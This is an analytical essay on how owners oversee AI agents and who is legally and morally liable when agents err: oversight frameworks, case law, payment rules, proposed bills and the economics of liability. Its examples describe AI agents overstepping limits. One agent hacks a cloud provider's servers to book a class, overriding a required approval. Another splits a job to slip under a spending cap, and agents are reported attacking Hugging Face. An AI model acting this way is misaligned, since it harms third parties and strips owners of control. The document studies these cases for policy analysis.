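If an owner cannot follow an agent while it works, she can do more before it starts and after it finishes. Baum and colleagues call the first part anticipatory oversight. They argue that it should supplement the usual kind, in which a person watches and intervenes. The owner writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the landlord it might look like this:

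- **Purposes:** keep every flat safe and heated, and deal with urgent faults first.
- **Authorization boundaries:** use only registered tradespeople, and approve no job over $1,500.
- **Considerations:** give priority to tenants with babies, and treat all buildings alike.
- **Escalation triggers:** hand the job back to her if two quotes differ by more than half, or if one firm gets more than a fifth of the week's work.

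The agent then works within these rules. Afterwards the landlord reads a selection of its decisions and the reasons it recorded, and revises the rules. Baum and colleagues expect the first version to be incomplete, because people often discover what they care about only when something goes wrong. For example, the landlord may find that the cheapest roofer never works at weekends, and realize that she minds tenants waiting until Monday with a leaking ceiling. Baum and colleagues envisage reviews during a task, at the end of a day and over longer periods.

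Escalation triggers address the problem of speed because the owner reviews only the cases that meet a condition she chose. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user for permission if its automatic checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Some evidence suggests that people take rarer and more important decisions more seriously. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. However, users may be rejecting plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

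Rules also have to bind the agent, and Baum and colleagues describe three ways to do this: training the model to respond to them, building restrictions into the agent's software, and putting limits around it, such as an isolated computing environment or a monitor that hands control back to a person. The landlord's $1,500 ceiling can be enforced from outside the agent, so it would hold even if the model ignored it. The rule "treat all buildings alike" is hard to enforce from outside, so it depends on the model.

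### Four ways the rules can fail

Baum and colleagues sort the failures by the stage at which they occur and identify who should answer for each, in the moral sense of giving an explanation and a justification. Being answerable in this sense does not settle who pays compensation.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with the landlord | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The owner's rules are incomplete or unsuitable. | She forgets to limit repeat visits for the same fault. | The owner |
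| Translation | The system cannot take up a rule in a form the agent can use. | The product has settings for price and firm, but none for tenants with babies. | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent does not follow the rule while it works. | It splits a $2,400 job into two jobs under the ceiling. | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares what the agent did with the rules. | She stops opening the weekly report. | The owner, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

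Earlier examples fit this scheme. Because AP2 has no standard field for shoe size, a user who told her agent her size could still run into a translation failure. The compaction that dropped Summer Yue's instruction to wait was a compliance failure. A single harm can involve more than one of these failures. If the agent splits a job and the landlord never reads the report that would have shown the split, both she and the provider have something to explain. Baum and colleagues hold that each is fully answerable, and that neither can reduce their share by pointing to the other.

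The scheme covers one owner and her agents, but not several owners who share an agent or agents of different owners that negotiate with each other. Baum and colleagues admit that it is demanding for the owner, who has to read the agent's record regularly, revise her rules and remember why she wrote them. They expect an owner without support to fail in practice even if the software works well. Sampling reduces the reading, but reviewing 300 decisions at 30 seconds each still takes two and a half hours.

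### The illusion of control

Written rules and a file of inspection reports look like control even if nobody uses them. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre", and cite research by Faas and colleagues on how placing a human in a process can make its decisions seem legitimate even when that person did not really control them. The landlord could sign a report every Friday for a year without reading one, and a tenant, a court or the landlord herself might take the signatures as proof that she was supervising the agent.

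Baum and colleagues offer ways to recognize the problem but do not claim to prevent it. Writing rules that give reasons is harder to do as a formality than ticking boxes. Inspection should cover patterns over time, and a system that records a million justifications no one can read fails their test. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants reviewed finished work, they sincerely tried to check the agent, but the better display made them more confident in the errors they missed. This suggests that asking an owner whether she feels in control is a poor test of whether she is.

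A more reliable test would copy Anthropic's experiment. Someone could add an invoice for a fictitious repair to the landlord's weekly report and see whether she questions it. If she misses several, she could shorten the report, lower the agent's ceiling or pay somebody else to review it. Baum and colleagues argue that if a high-risk agent cannot meet the requirements of anticipatory oversight, its owner should wait to deploy it until the technology can meet them.

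## Liability without supervision

The landlord who signs her agent's weekly reports without reading them may still have to pay for what it does. Suppose the agent misreads a message and orders seven boilers at $1,400 each for a flat that needs one. The bill is $9,800, just under her daily cap of $10,000. In the same week, the agent gives a building's door code to a stranger, who steals a tenant's television. She learns of both the following Monday.

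The wholesaler wants its money and the tenant wants compensation, and neither has to show that the landlord was supervising the agent. The wholesaler probably only has to show that the order came from the landlord's software, but the tenant will usually have to show that somebody was careless.

### Agency law and the right to control

If a human property manager had done these things, a court would apply the law of agency. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on her behalf and "subject to" her control, and the agent consents. A principal who has the right to give instructions but never gives any is still a principal. A landlord who goes abroad for a month must therefore honour the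 contracts that her manager makes within his authority. If he is her employee, vicarious liability also requires her to compensate people he carelessly harms in the course of his work, however well she chose him.

An AI agent fits the definition badly because the definition requires two persons, and software is not a person in law. It cannot consent to act for anyone, and it owes no duty of loyalty that a court could enforce. The control requirement also fits many users poorly. An employer may direct how an employee works, but a Muse customer can tell Meta's software what to buy without being able to direct how it does so.

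The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, as the American law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Agency law can still apply to the company behind the software. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring tools was the employer's agent, and so liable for discrimination.

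Treating the AI agent as a tool hurts the landlord in her dispute with the wholesaler. A principal can sometimes refuse a contract because her human agent exceeded his authority and the other side had no good reason to think he was authorized. The owner of a tool can hardly make that argument. Dickinson Wright concludes that a company cannot claim its AI agent went off on a "frolic", the old legal term for an employee leaving his work to do something of his own.

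The same view helps the landlord in her dispute with the tenant. Vicarious liability usually requires an employee. If a human manager had carelessly given out the door code, the tenant could claim from the landlord without showing that she did anything wrong. Because software gave it out, he generally has to show that a person was careless.

### Orders that nobody reviewed

American statutes on electronic agents deal fairly directly with transactions that nobody supervised. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. The drafters had much simpler software in mind, but the law firm Dickinson Wright applies the Act to AI agents and warns that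 an order an agent places is "probably your agreement".

The Act sometimes lets an individual cancel a transaction if she made an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent and had no chance to correct it. Typing 7 instead of 1 on a website without a confirmation page might qualify. This rule does not help the landlord, because her own agent made the error.

She could fall back on the general law of mistake, which may release a party if the other side knew of the error. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a 2020 Singapore case, Quoine v B2C2, in which that argument failed. A technical fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused the trading program of another company, B2C2, to sell Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to reverse the trades, but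 the court held that they were binding. The majority judged B2C2's knowledge by what its programmer knew when he wrote the program, and he knew of no mistake. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the price was anything but a gross error.

Those programs followed fixed rules. An AI agent may make choices its programmer never considered, so the programmer's state of mind when writing it reveals little. IMDA's paper, from a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, describes problems with both approaches. If courts look to the programmer's state of mind, a company that controls an agent could disclaim liability because the agent behaved unexpectedly. If they look to what a reasonable trader would have thought, nobody can be sure which deals will stand. The landlord would probably lose either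 way, because landlords do buy seven boilers at a time and the wholesaler had no reason to suspect an error.

Owners also answer for what their software tells people. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's website chatbot told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline then refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the man about C$650 in damages. The airline was liable even though no employee had seen the conversation. The law firm Dickinson Wright expects American courts to rule the same way. The case is a modest precedent, though, because a small-claims tribunal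 does not bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information.

### Harm to people outside the contract

The tenant's claim over the television would most likely be for negligence. Such a claim generally requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty to be careful, neglected some reasonable precaution, and through that neglect caused a kind of harm that the law recognizes, according to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion in Washington about rogue agents.

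Negligence law requires the owner of an AI agent to take the precautions a reasonable person would take, which do not include constant supervision. If a landlord's agent sends a door code to the wrong person, her absence at that moment may have been reasonable, since no one could read every message the agent sends. But she may have been careless earlier, by giving the agent codes it did not need, choosing a product with a known fault, or ignoring a previous complaint. Courts have hardly begun to work out what precautions are reasonable for AI agents.

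California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not itself make the landlord liable, because the tenant would still have to prove his case. She could also still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the agent did not cause it, or that others were partly at fault.

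Strict liability does not require carelessness. Its most familiar form, product liability, applies to companies that make or sell defective products, so it tends to reach the provider rather than the owner. Dickinson Wright reports that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products, and that in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025) a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin, would classify AI systems as products by statute, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

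The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defects in AI systems that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Coyle, a British lawyer, explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that courts may in certain circumstances presume a defect or a causal link, which the maker then has to disprove. This matters for AI agents because an injured person can rarely examine the software.

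The directive does not cover pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or property damage. If a defective agent ignored a tenant's messages about a leak and the water ruined his furniture, he might have a claim against the provider. The landlord with six spare boilers would have no claim, nor would someone whose agent bought the wrong shoes. In Britain, strict product liability still applies mainly to physical goods.

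### Who bears a disputed payment

Most disputes over an agent's spending will be about small sums, and the user will first ask her bank or card issuer for the money back. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a summary by the law firm Goodwin, explains that American rules differ by means of payment. Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 apply a consent test to payments generally.

| Rule | What it covers | When the payment counts as authorized | Who usually bears the loss |
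|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E (US) | Electronic transfers from a consumer's account | The consumer gave the agent her credentials and has not told the bank that the permission is over | The consumer |
| Regulation Z (US) | Consumer credit cards | Whoever paid had actual, implied or apparent authority | The consumer, or in practice the merchant if she did not accept the goods or they did not arrive as agreed |
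| UCC Article 4A (US) | Commercial payment orders and wire transfers | The bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The customer |
| Payment Services Regulations (UK) | Payments through banks and other payment firms | The payer consented in the form agreed with her bank, usually with a PIN or fingerprint | The consumer if she consented, otherwise usually the bank |

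Regulation E gives the clearest example of how handing over credentials can make a person liable for an agent's spending. Suppose a woman gives an agent her debit card details and tells it to spend up to $50 on flowers, and it spends $400. If a thief had stolen the card and spent the same amount, reporting the theft within two business days would normally limit her loss to $50. Because she gave the agent the details herself, the law presumes that she authorized the whole $400, and her spending limit doesn't bind the bank. She is protected only from the moment she tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission, which she has no reason to do until she notices the overspending.

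The consumer would probably fail if she argued that an AI agent is not a "person" to whom she gave access under the regulation. Goodwin treats human and AI recipients of credentials alike, and if the agent is merely her instrument, she made the payment herself. Wells Fargo's terms establish the same result by contract, treating the customer as having authorized everything an agent starts.

A credit card gives her a better chance. The agent's apparent authority arguably covers purchases she did not want, but American law separately lets consumers dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The issuer investigates and credits her account, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. Goodwin warns merchants that customers who simply dislike what an agent chose have a reason to claim that it was not delivered as agreed. The buyer of the size 10 running shoes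 could try this, though the merchant delivered exactly the pair on her signed list.

Companies have the least protection. If an agent with access to a firm's payment system sends $80,000 to the wrong supplier, and the bank has followed the agreed security procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the firm even if nobody there authorized it.

In British law, liability for a payment depends first on consent. According to Coyle, a consumer who authenticates a payment is ordinarily bound by it, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket. But the bank must prove it applied the authentication properly. It must generally refund her if it did not apply strong authentication, an extra identity check for electronic payments, when the law required it. It must also refund unauthorized payments unless it can show fraud or gross negligence on her part. The Financial Ombudsman Service,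 which settles complaints against banks, has found that someone who hands over a card and PIN without restriction may have authorized the payments that follow, but it has often sided with customers where the pattern of spending suggested fraud.

British rules on reimbursing fraud victims do not fit AI agents well. Banks reimburse many people whom fraudsters trick into authorizing payments. If a fraudster tricks the agent instead, the customer makes no judgment at the time of payment, and it is unclear how tests of a person's reasonable care would apply. Coyle expects such losses to stay with consumers or banks unless the law changes.

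A user who cannot recover from her bank may still have a claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin thinks most of the legal risk lies here, because no American statute settles whether the provider is liable. A court would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement, but the passenger has one hour between planes to clear customs and check her bags in again. She could argue that she obviously wanted a usable ticket, and the provider could answer that she never mentioned connections. British consumers can also claim that the provider performed the service badly, but Coyle notes that the usual remedies are a repair, another attempt or a lower price, which help little after an irreversible payment.

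### Terms that make the customer responsible

A claim against the provider depends partly on the provider's terms. Dickinson Wright describes an unnamed large AI provider whose updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Contracts generally bind only the people who made them, so the landlord's tenant could still sue the provider. If he sues the landlord instead, these terms may stop her from passing the cost on to the provider.

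IMDA's working group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with all the risk. A firm with good lawyers can negotiate over these disclaimers. Similarly, Goodwin says large shops can shift the risk of unauthorized agent purchases to the agent platform by contract, but small ones usually cannot. The working group also doubted that general warnings achieve much, since users can't act on a statement that the agent may behave unexpectedly. But a provider of a general-purpose agent would struggle to list every specific risk.

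Legislatures can restrict contract terms that let the party with the most influence over an agent's behaviour shift liability to the party with the least. Singapore and Britain already have laws against unfair contract terms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations" and separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers.

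### Hacking and the AI Agent Accountability Act

Criminal law is harder to apply to an owner who was not watching, because most crimes require a particular state of mind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and lets victims with at least $5,000 in losses sue. The law firm Dickinson Wright notes that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into computers.

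OpenAI's agents have made the problem urgent. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer access and unfair competition laws, arguing that the company cannot escape liability by blaming an AI. OpenAI is contesting the case, pointing to its published technical report and a model it held back. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

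On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both operators and developers liable for hacking, criminally as well as in civil suits, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes a different test for each:

- An **operator** would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
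- A **developer** would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent was capable of hacking.

The federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either of them.

The developer's test resembles negligence, because "had reason to know" covers a company that should have realized the danger and did not. The operator's test is less clear. Almost everyone who runs an agent does so knowingly, so liability depends mostly on the meaning of "recklessly". In law, a reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway. A court would not recognize software as capable of this, so a judge would need to look at the operator. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an article by Hawley that supports this reading, in which users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a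 reckless way".

On that reading, Alice, a user who lets an agent book her gym class and never imagines that it could hack anything, would not be liable, but someone who had seen the agent break into one website and left it running would be. The bill would therefore make only some inattentive owners liable. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply if an agent bought the wrong boiler.

The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, when the law firm Crowell & Moring published *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*. The firm lists it among proposals for the Congress that begins in January 2027, along with the CLAIM Act, a House bill that would also let people sue over hacking by agents. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the senators would have to reintroduce theirs. Some members of both parties favour such rules, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected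 further regulation of AI.

### The class-booking agent

IMDA's working group tested existing law on a case in which the owner took nearly every precaution one could ask of her. Company Y sells a personal AI assistant that operates a computer as a person would. Its terms prohibit illegal uses, warn that the assistant may act unexpectedly, and make users responsible for what it does. Alice uses the assistant for everyday errands. She gives it access to a document, stored with cloud company Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details. The card has a spending limit. In every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or with serious consequences.

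Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance at that time, so the agent cannot read the document and hacks into Z's servers to get the data. The intrusion lengthens the outage and accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it thought it needed Alice's approval for the hack, but went ahead because it concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

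### Alice's case under negligence

Z and its customers want compensation. Under negligence, they would have to show what somebody in the chain should have done differently.

| Party | Precautions it could have taken | Difficulty for the claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, block illegal acts and disclose remaining weaknesses | It cannot anticipate every use of a general model. |
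| Maker of the browser tool | Block sites known to be harmful | The tool worked as intended. |
| Company Y | Test whether the agent follows instructions, add approval steps and disclose risks | It may not have owed a duty to strangers. |
| Alice | Give cautious instructions and watch the agent | She gave the instructions, and constant watching would defeat the purpose of the agent. |
| Z | Protect its servers | It had industry-standard security, so this does not reduce its claim. |

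It is uncertain whether Y in particular owes a duty of care. Harm to outsiders was foreseeable in general terms, but Singapore's courts also require a close enough relationship between the parties, and a duty to anyone an agent might affect would be a duty to the whole world. In favour of a duty, Y sells its product for use at scale and can be expected to keep it secure.

Alice's conduct would probably meet the standard of a reasonable non-technical user, which the group suggested applying because Y markets the agent to the general public. Her instruction to ask first may also help her on causation. If the agent read it and went ahead regardless, a better-worded instruction might have made no difference. The evidence that the agent did so is its written reasoning, which is not always a faithful account of how a model reached its decision.

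The claim can also fail on foreseeability, even if somebody was careless. A defendant is liable only for types of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, though the exact way the harm came about need not be foreseeable. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that causes other people financial loss by stealing from their accounts. The company running it may never have imagined theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial loss, so it may still be liable.

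This is harder to apply to Alice's assistant, because hacking a cloud company seems a huge leap from booking a class. Some members of the group replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so even unforeseeable acts are foreseeable. That goes too far, because every possible harm would then be foreseeable and the test would exclude nothing. A narrower argument has become stronger since the paper appeared in May 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, so a company that sells a computer-using agent can hardly claim that nobody could foresee one breaking into a server to finish a task. Alice may not follow such news, so she can still make that claim with some justification.

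The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care. In that case, negligence law would leave the loss with Z and its customers, who had no part in choosing the agent.

### Alice's case under strict liability

Under strict liability, the claimants would not have to show that anyone was careless. The working group considered making a defined group, such as the model developer, Y and any business deploying the agent, liable together. Z could sue any of them, and they would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Dividing it could take years of technical argument, so the law might name one company to pay first and recover from the others later. Alice would probably fall outside the group, since IMDA classes her as an end user and not a deployer.

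Suppose Z loses $200,000 and 50 of its customers lose $4,000 each to identity theft, $400,000 in all. If everyone took care, negligence law would award them nothing. Under strict liability they could recover the full amount even if nobody could have foreseen the hack, unless the rule itself covered only foreseeable harm. Legislators could also cap damages or allow claims only from those within one step of the agent's action. If Z counts as one step away and its customers as two, Z could recover its $200,000 and the customers would get nothing.

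Some members of the group favoured strict liability because it spares victims from having to trace a fault through training, design and use. Others objected that agents can cause harm in so many ways that companies could not estimate what they might owe. They added that strict liability would treat a company that tested its agent thoroughly like one that did not, and that users who are never liable might become careless. Defenders answered that even a careful company knowingly sells an unpredictable agent. As compromises, the group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, and having courts presume fault unless the company disproves it.

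Another form of strict liability would make Alice liable because she brought in the agent. Under Rylands v Fletcher, an 1868 English case about a reservoir that burst and flooded a neighbouring mine, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto the land must pay if it escapes and does damage. Some members of the group thought an agent that exceeds its instructions resembles the water, but others did not want to class AI agents as dangerous things.

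IMDA's paper summarizes a discussion and does not state what a court would decide. Most of the group thought ordinary contract and negligence law could handle many cases, but expected claimants to have serious trouble proving their claims. They left open who should bear harm that nobody could foresee.

### Whether an owner who was not watching should answer

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called the responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it does. Neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns from experience can fully predict its behaviour, so it seems that neither can rightly be held responsible for what it does. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

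His argument is about moral responsibility, and the law can close part of the gap without settling that question. Strict liability would compensate Z even if no one had done wrong. The premise about control can also be challenged, because a person can control a machine without predicting each of its actions. The landlord could not predict the seven boilers, but she chose the cap, the suppliers the agent could order from and the access it had.

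The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone, which Hu and Rong applied to companies run by software, from her studies of accidents. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects a technology and its makers by directing misplaced blame at a human. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, a light on the control panel led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and much of the blame went to the operators.

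AI agents could produce both problems. Nobody may be at fault in Alice's case, yet Y's terms make her responsible for everything. Under Regulation E, the woman who asked for $50 of flowers pays for $400 worth, although her instruction was clear and she had no part in making the software that ignored it. These outcomes follow from the rules that are easiest to apply. A bank can quickly establish that she gave the agent her card, but finding out why the agent overspent would take much longer.

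Baum and colleagues nevertheless think that an owner who chose to deploy an agent must answer for what it does, whether or not she was at fault. They base this "strict moral answerability" on her earlier opportunity to take precautions. Alice would owe Z an account of why she gave the agent her data and how she instructed it. If the account is good, nobody has grounds to blame her, but it would still be wrong for her to refuse to give one because she was asleep.

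This seems to justify asking the owner for an explanation, but it is a much weaker reason for making her pay. Two people could give identical agents identical instructions and take the same precautions, and only one of the agents might hack a server. Having to explain herself is a light burden for the unlucky owner, but a debt of $400,000 is not.

An owner's responsibility should also depend on whether she had a real opportunity to limit the agent. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home and gives it every password has had many. An employee whose company installs an agent on her computer may have had none, and a shopper who had to accept the terms or go without had few. Y decided what its agent could do, how much to test it and when it had to ask for approval, so on Baum and colleagues' own reasoning Y is more responsible than Alice, whatever its terms make her accept.

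## Whether liability changes what owners do

Making Alice or company Y pay for the hack would compensate the victims but wouldn't undo the breach. Supporters of liability usually also expect the threat of paying to make owners and providers careful beforehand. Senator Hawley told a hearing on 30 September 2026 that AI companies would probably pay "a little bit more attention" to training their agents if they knew they would be liable, MeriTalk reported. Economists have a simple model of when such a prediction holds.

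### The cost of care and the expected payout

Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, an encyclopedia article, sets out the standard version. A person who may harm strangers spends some amount on care, x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as he spends more. If an accident does harm h and he is strictly liable for it, his expected cost is:

**Expected cost = x + p(x) × h**

An owner who is liable for everything the victims lose chooses the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm. He stops spending on care when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Because he bears both costs, the choice that is cheapest for him is also the best one for society.

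Suppose Ben runs an agent that buys concert tickets for customers. There is a 10% chance that during the year it will break into a stranger's computer system and do $100,000 of damage. Ben could spend time worth $3,000 testing the agent and restricting what it can reach, which would cut the chance to 2%. If he is liable for the damage, his expected cost is $10,000 if he does nothing and $5,000 if he takes these precautions ($3,000 of his time plus $2,000 in expected damages). He therefore takes them, and he runs the agent only if it earns him more than $5,000 a year.

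Under a negligence rule he would take care too, because spending the $3,000 frees him from liability even if the agent still does the damage. But he would run the agent for any profit above $3,000, although running it costs him and the strangers $5,000 together. Shavell argues more generally that negligence law can make people careful but lets them do too much of a risky activity.

### Changing one condition at a time

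The result depends on whether care works, whether Ben can pay, and whether victims can find him. The table changes one of these conditions at a time and keeps strict liability throughout.

| Situation | Expected cost without care | Expected cost with care | Does Ben take care? | He runs the agent if it earns more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $10,000 | $5,000 | Yes | $5,000 |
| Care cuts the chance only to 9.8% | $10,000 | $12,800 | No | $10,000 |
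| Ben owns only $20,000 | $2,000 | $3,400 | No | $2,000 |
| Victims trace the harm to Ben 30% of the time | $3,000 | $3,600 | No | $3,000 |

If care barely works, Ben cannot control his agent, and liability will not make him careful, because $3,000 of care would prevent only $200 of expected harm. Liability still affects whether he runs the agent at all, since an agent that earns $6,000 a year is no longer worth having. Negligence law would not have this effect, because a court could hardly blame Ben for skipping such a poor precaution. He would owe nothing and could run the agent however little it earned. Asking a person to approve each step may also be a precaution that barely works, given that only 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused the dangerous command.

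If Ben owns $20,000, a court cannot take more than that from him, so he treats a $100,000 judgment as a $20,000 one. Economists call such people judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that they take too little care and take up too many risky activities. The strangers still face $10,000 of expected harm, but Ben will run the agent for any profit above $2,000. He would need to own at least $37,500 before care paid for itself. Under negligence he would need only $30,000, because care would free him from liability instead of just making it less likely.

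Tracing has a similar threshold. Taking care costs Ben $3,000 and saves him $8,000 in expected damages if victims always find him. If they find him less than 37.5% of the time, care saves him less than it costs.

### What better tracing adds

The three conditions combine into one test:

**Care pays if: chance of being traced × drop in the chance of harm × what the owner can pay > cost of care**

Because the terms multiply, a low value for one can cancel high values for the others. If Ben has enough money and his precautions work, raising the chance of tracing from 30% to 100% makes him careful. If he has only $20,000, or if his precautions do nothing, he stays careless even when tracing is certain. Two moderate problems can also make him careless together when neither would alone. For example, if he has $60,000 and victims find him half the time, taking care is worth only $2,400 to him, so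 he skips it.

Tracing affects the decisions of an owner who has money but cannot control the agent. Ben would run an uncontrollable agent for $3,000 a year if victims traced it to him 30% of the time, but he would want $10,000 if they always did.

Courts can partly make up for poor tracing by raising damages. In Shavell's example of hard-to-trace pollution, doubling the damages restores the full incentive if victims identify the polluter half the time. This works for a rich company but not for an owner who could not pay the original amount.

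The model also assumes that Ben knows the risk. If he believes the chance is 1% and that care would cut it to 0.2%, he will expect care to save him only $800, and he won't take it. The model assumes, too, that victims sue. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives, and victims have little reason to sue over a loss smaller than the cost of suing. An agent that overcharged 10,000 people by $20 each would do $200,000 of harm, but its owner might never be sued unless the victims could combine their claims.

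### Texas oil companies that could not pay

The best field evidence on judgment-proof owners comes from the oil industry. When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it so that it doesn't pollute groundwater or leak methane. A small company can take the last of the oil, go bankrupt and leave the well open. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring operators to buy a bond to cover the costs that their own assets would not.

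Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured what happened next. Each firm had to get its bond when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator assigned the renewal months and firms could not change them, so Boomhower could compare the output of firms that already had a bond with that of firms whose turn had not yet come. He also compared Texas with Louisiana, to rule out the possibility that a national change in the industry had caused the results. The online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* gives these figures:

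| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Firms leaving the industry in a year | Up from about 11% to about 16% |
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving | Up from 16.5% to 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of firms leaving | 7.0% before, 7.1% after |
| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | Down about 5% |
| Wells abandoned unplugged, per lease, by departing firms | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 25% |
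| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

These results match the model closely. The large firms, which could already pay for their damage, barely changed. Small firms either behaved better or left. Insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), and the firms with the worst environmental records were among those that left. So part of the improvement came from bad operators leaving.

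The Texas case is useful here because the firms were already traceable. Each had a licence and a name on file with the regulator before the law. After it, each also had a financial backer, which charged the firm for its backing.

Such a law would be harder to apply to agents than to wells. A well stays where it is and its operator needs a licence, whereas anyone can run an agent without permission. Plugging a well costs between $20,000 and $180,000, but nobody has a comparable figure for the harm an agent might do.

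### Passing the risk to someone poorer

Later research shows how companies can avoid such costs even while everyone's name stays on record. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four American states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% change operators in a typical year, and the least valuable wells change hands most often, usually to a smaller company.

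Non-producing wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of the study. Wells that went to small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged. This suggests that some sellers were getting rid of the cleanup bill along with the well. There could also be an innocent reason for the transfers, since a small firm with low costs may be able to keep an old well going for longer, and transferred wells produce about as much as others.

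A company could limit its liability for a risky agent by putting it in a subsidiary with $5,000 in the bank. Every payment would still lead correctly to the subsidiary.

Regulators may also hesitate to pursue an owner who cannot pay. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes Diversified Energy, which had about 68,000 wells and revenue of $1.05 billion in 2023. Plugging the wells would cost $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion. Pennsylvania agreed to a settlement in which the company would plug 50 abandoned wells a year. At that pace, plugging its wells in that state alone would take about 740 years. Macey and colleagues think regulators held back because forcing the company to pay might bankrupt it and leave the public to plug the wells. They infer this motive from the regulators' actions, so it is plausible but unproven.

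### Insurance for owners of agents

Owners with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's 1986 example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of coverage spends 70% of the premium on coverage for losses he would never have had to pay. This is why some people propose making insurance compulsory.

Suppose the law requires Ben, who has $20,000, to insure his agent for the full $100,000. If the insurer can see whether he tests and restricts the agent, it will charge about $2,000 when he does and $10,000 when he doesn't, ignoring its own costs and profit. Taking care then saves him money again. If the insurer cannot see what he does, the premium is the same either way, so Ben doesn't take care. The insurer expects this and charges $10,000. He is as careless as before, but at least he now runs the agent only if it earns more than $10,000.

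Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that when insurers cannot observe how careful owners are, requiring owners to have a minimum amount of money may work better than requiring insurance, because insurance weakens the incentive to take care for everyone who buys it. Both requirements shut out some people whose activity would do more good than harm but who don't have the money.

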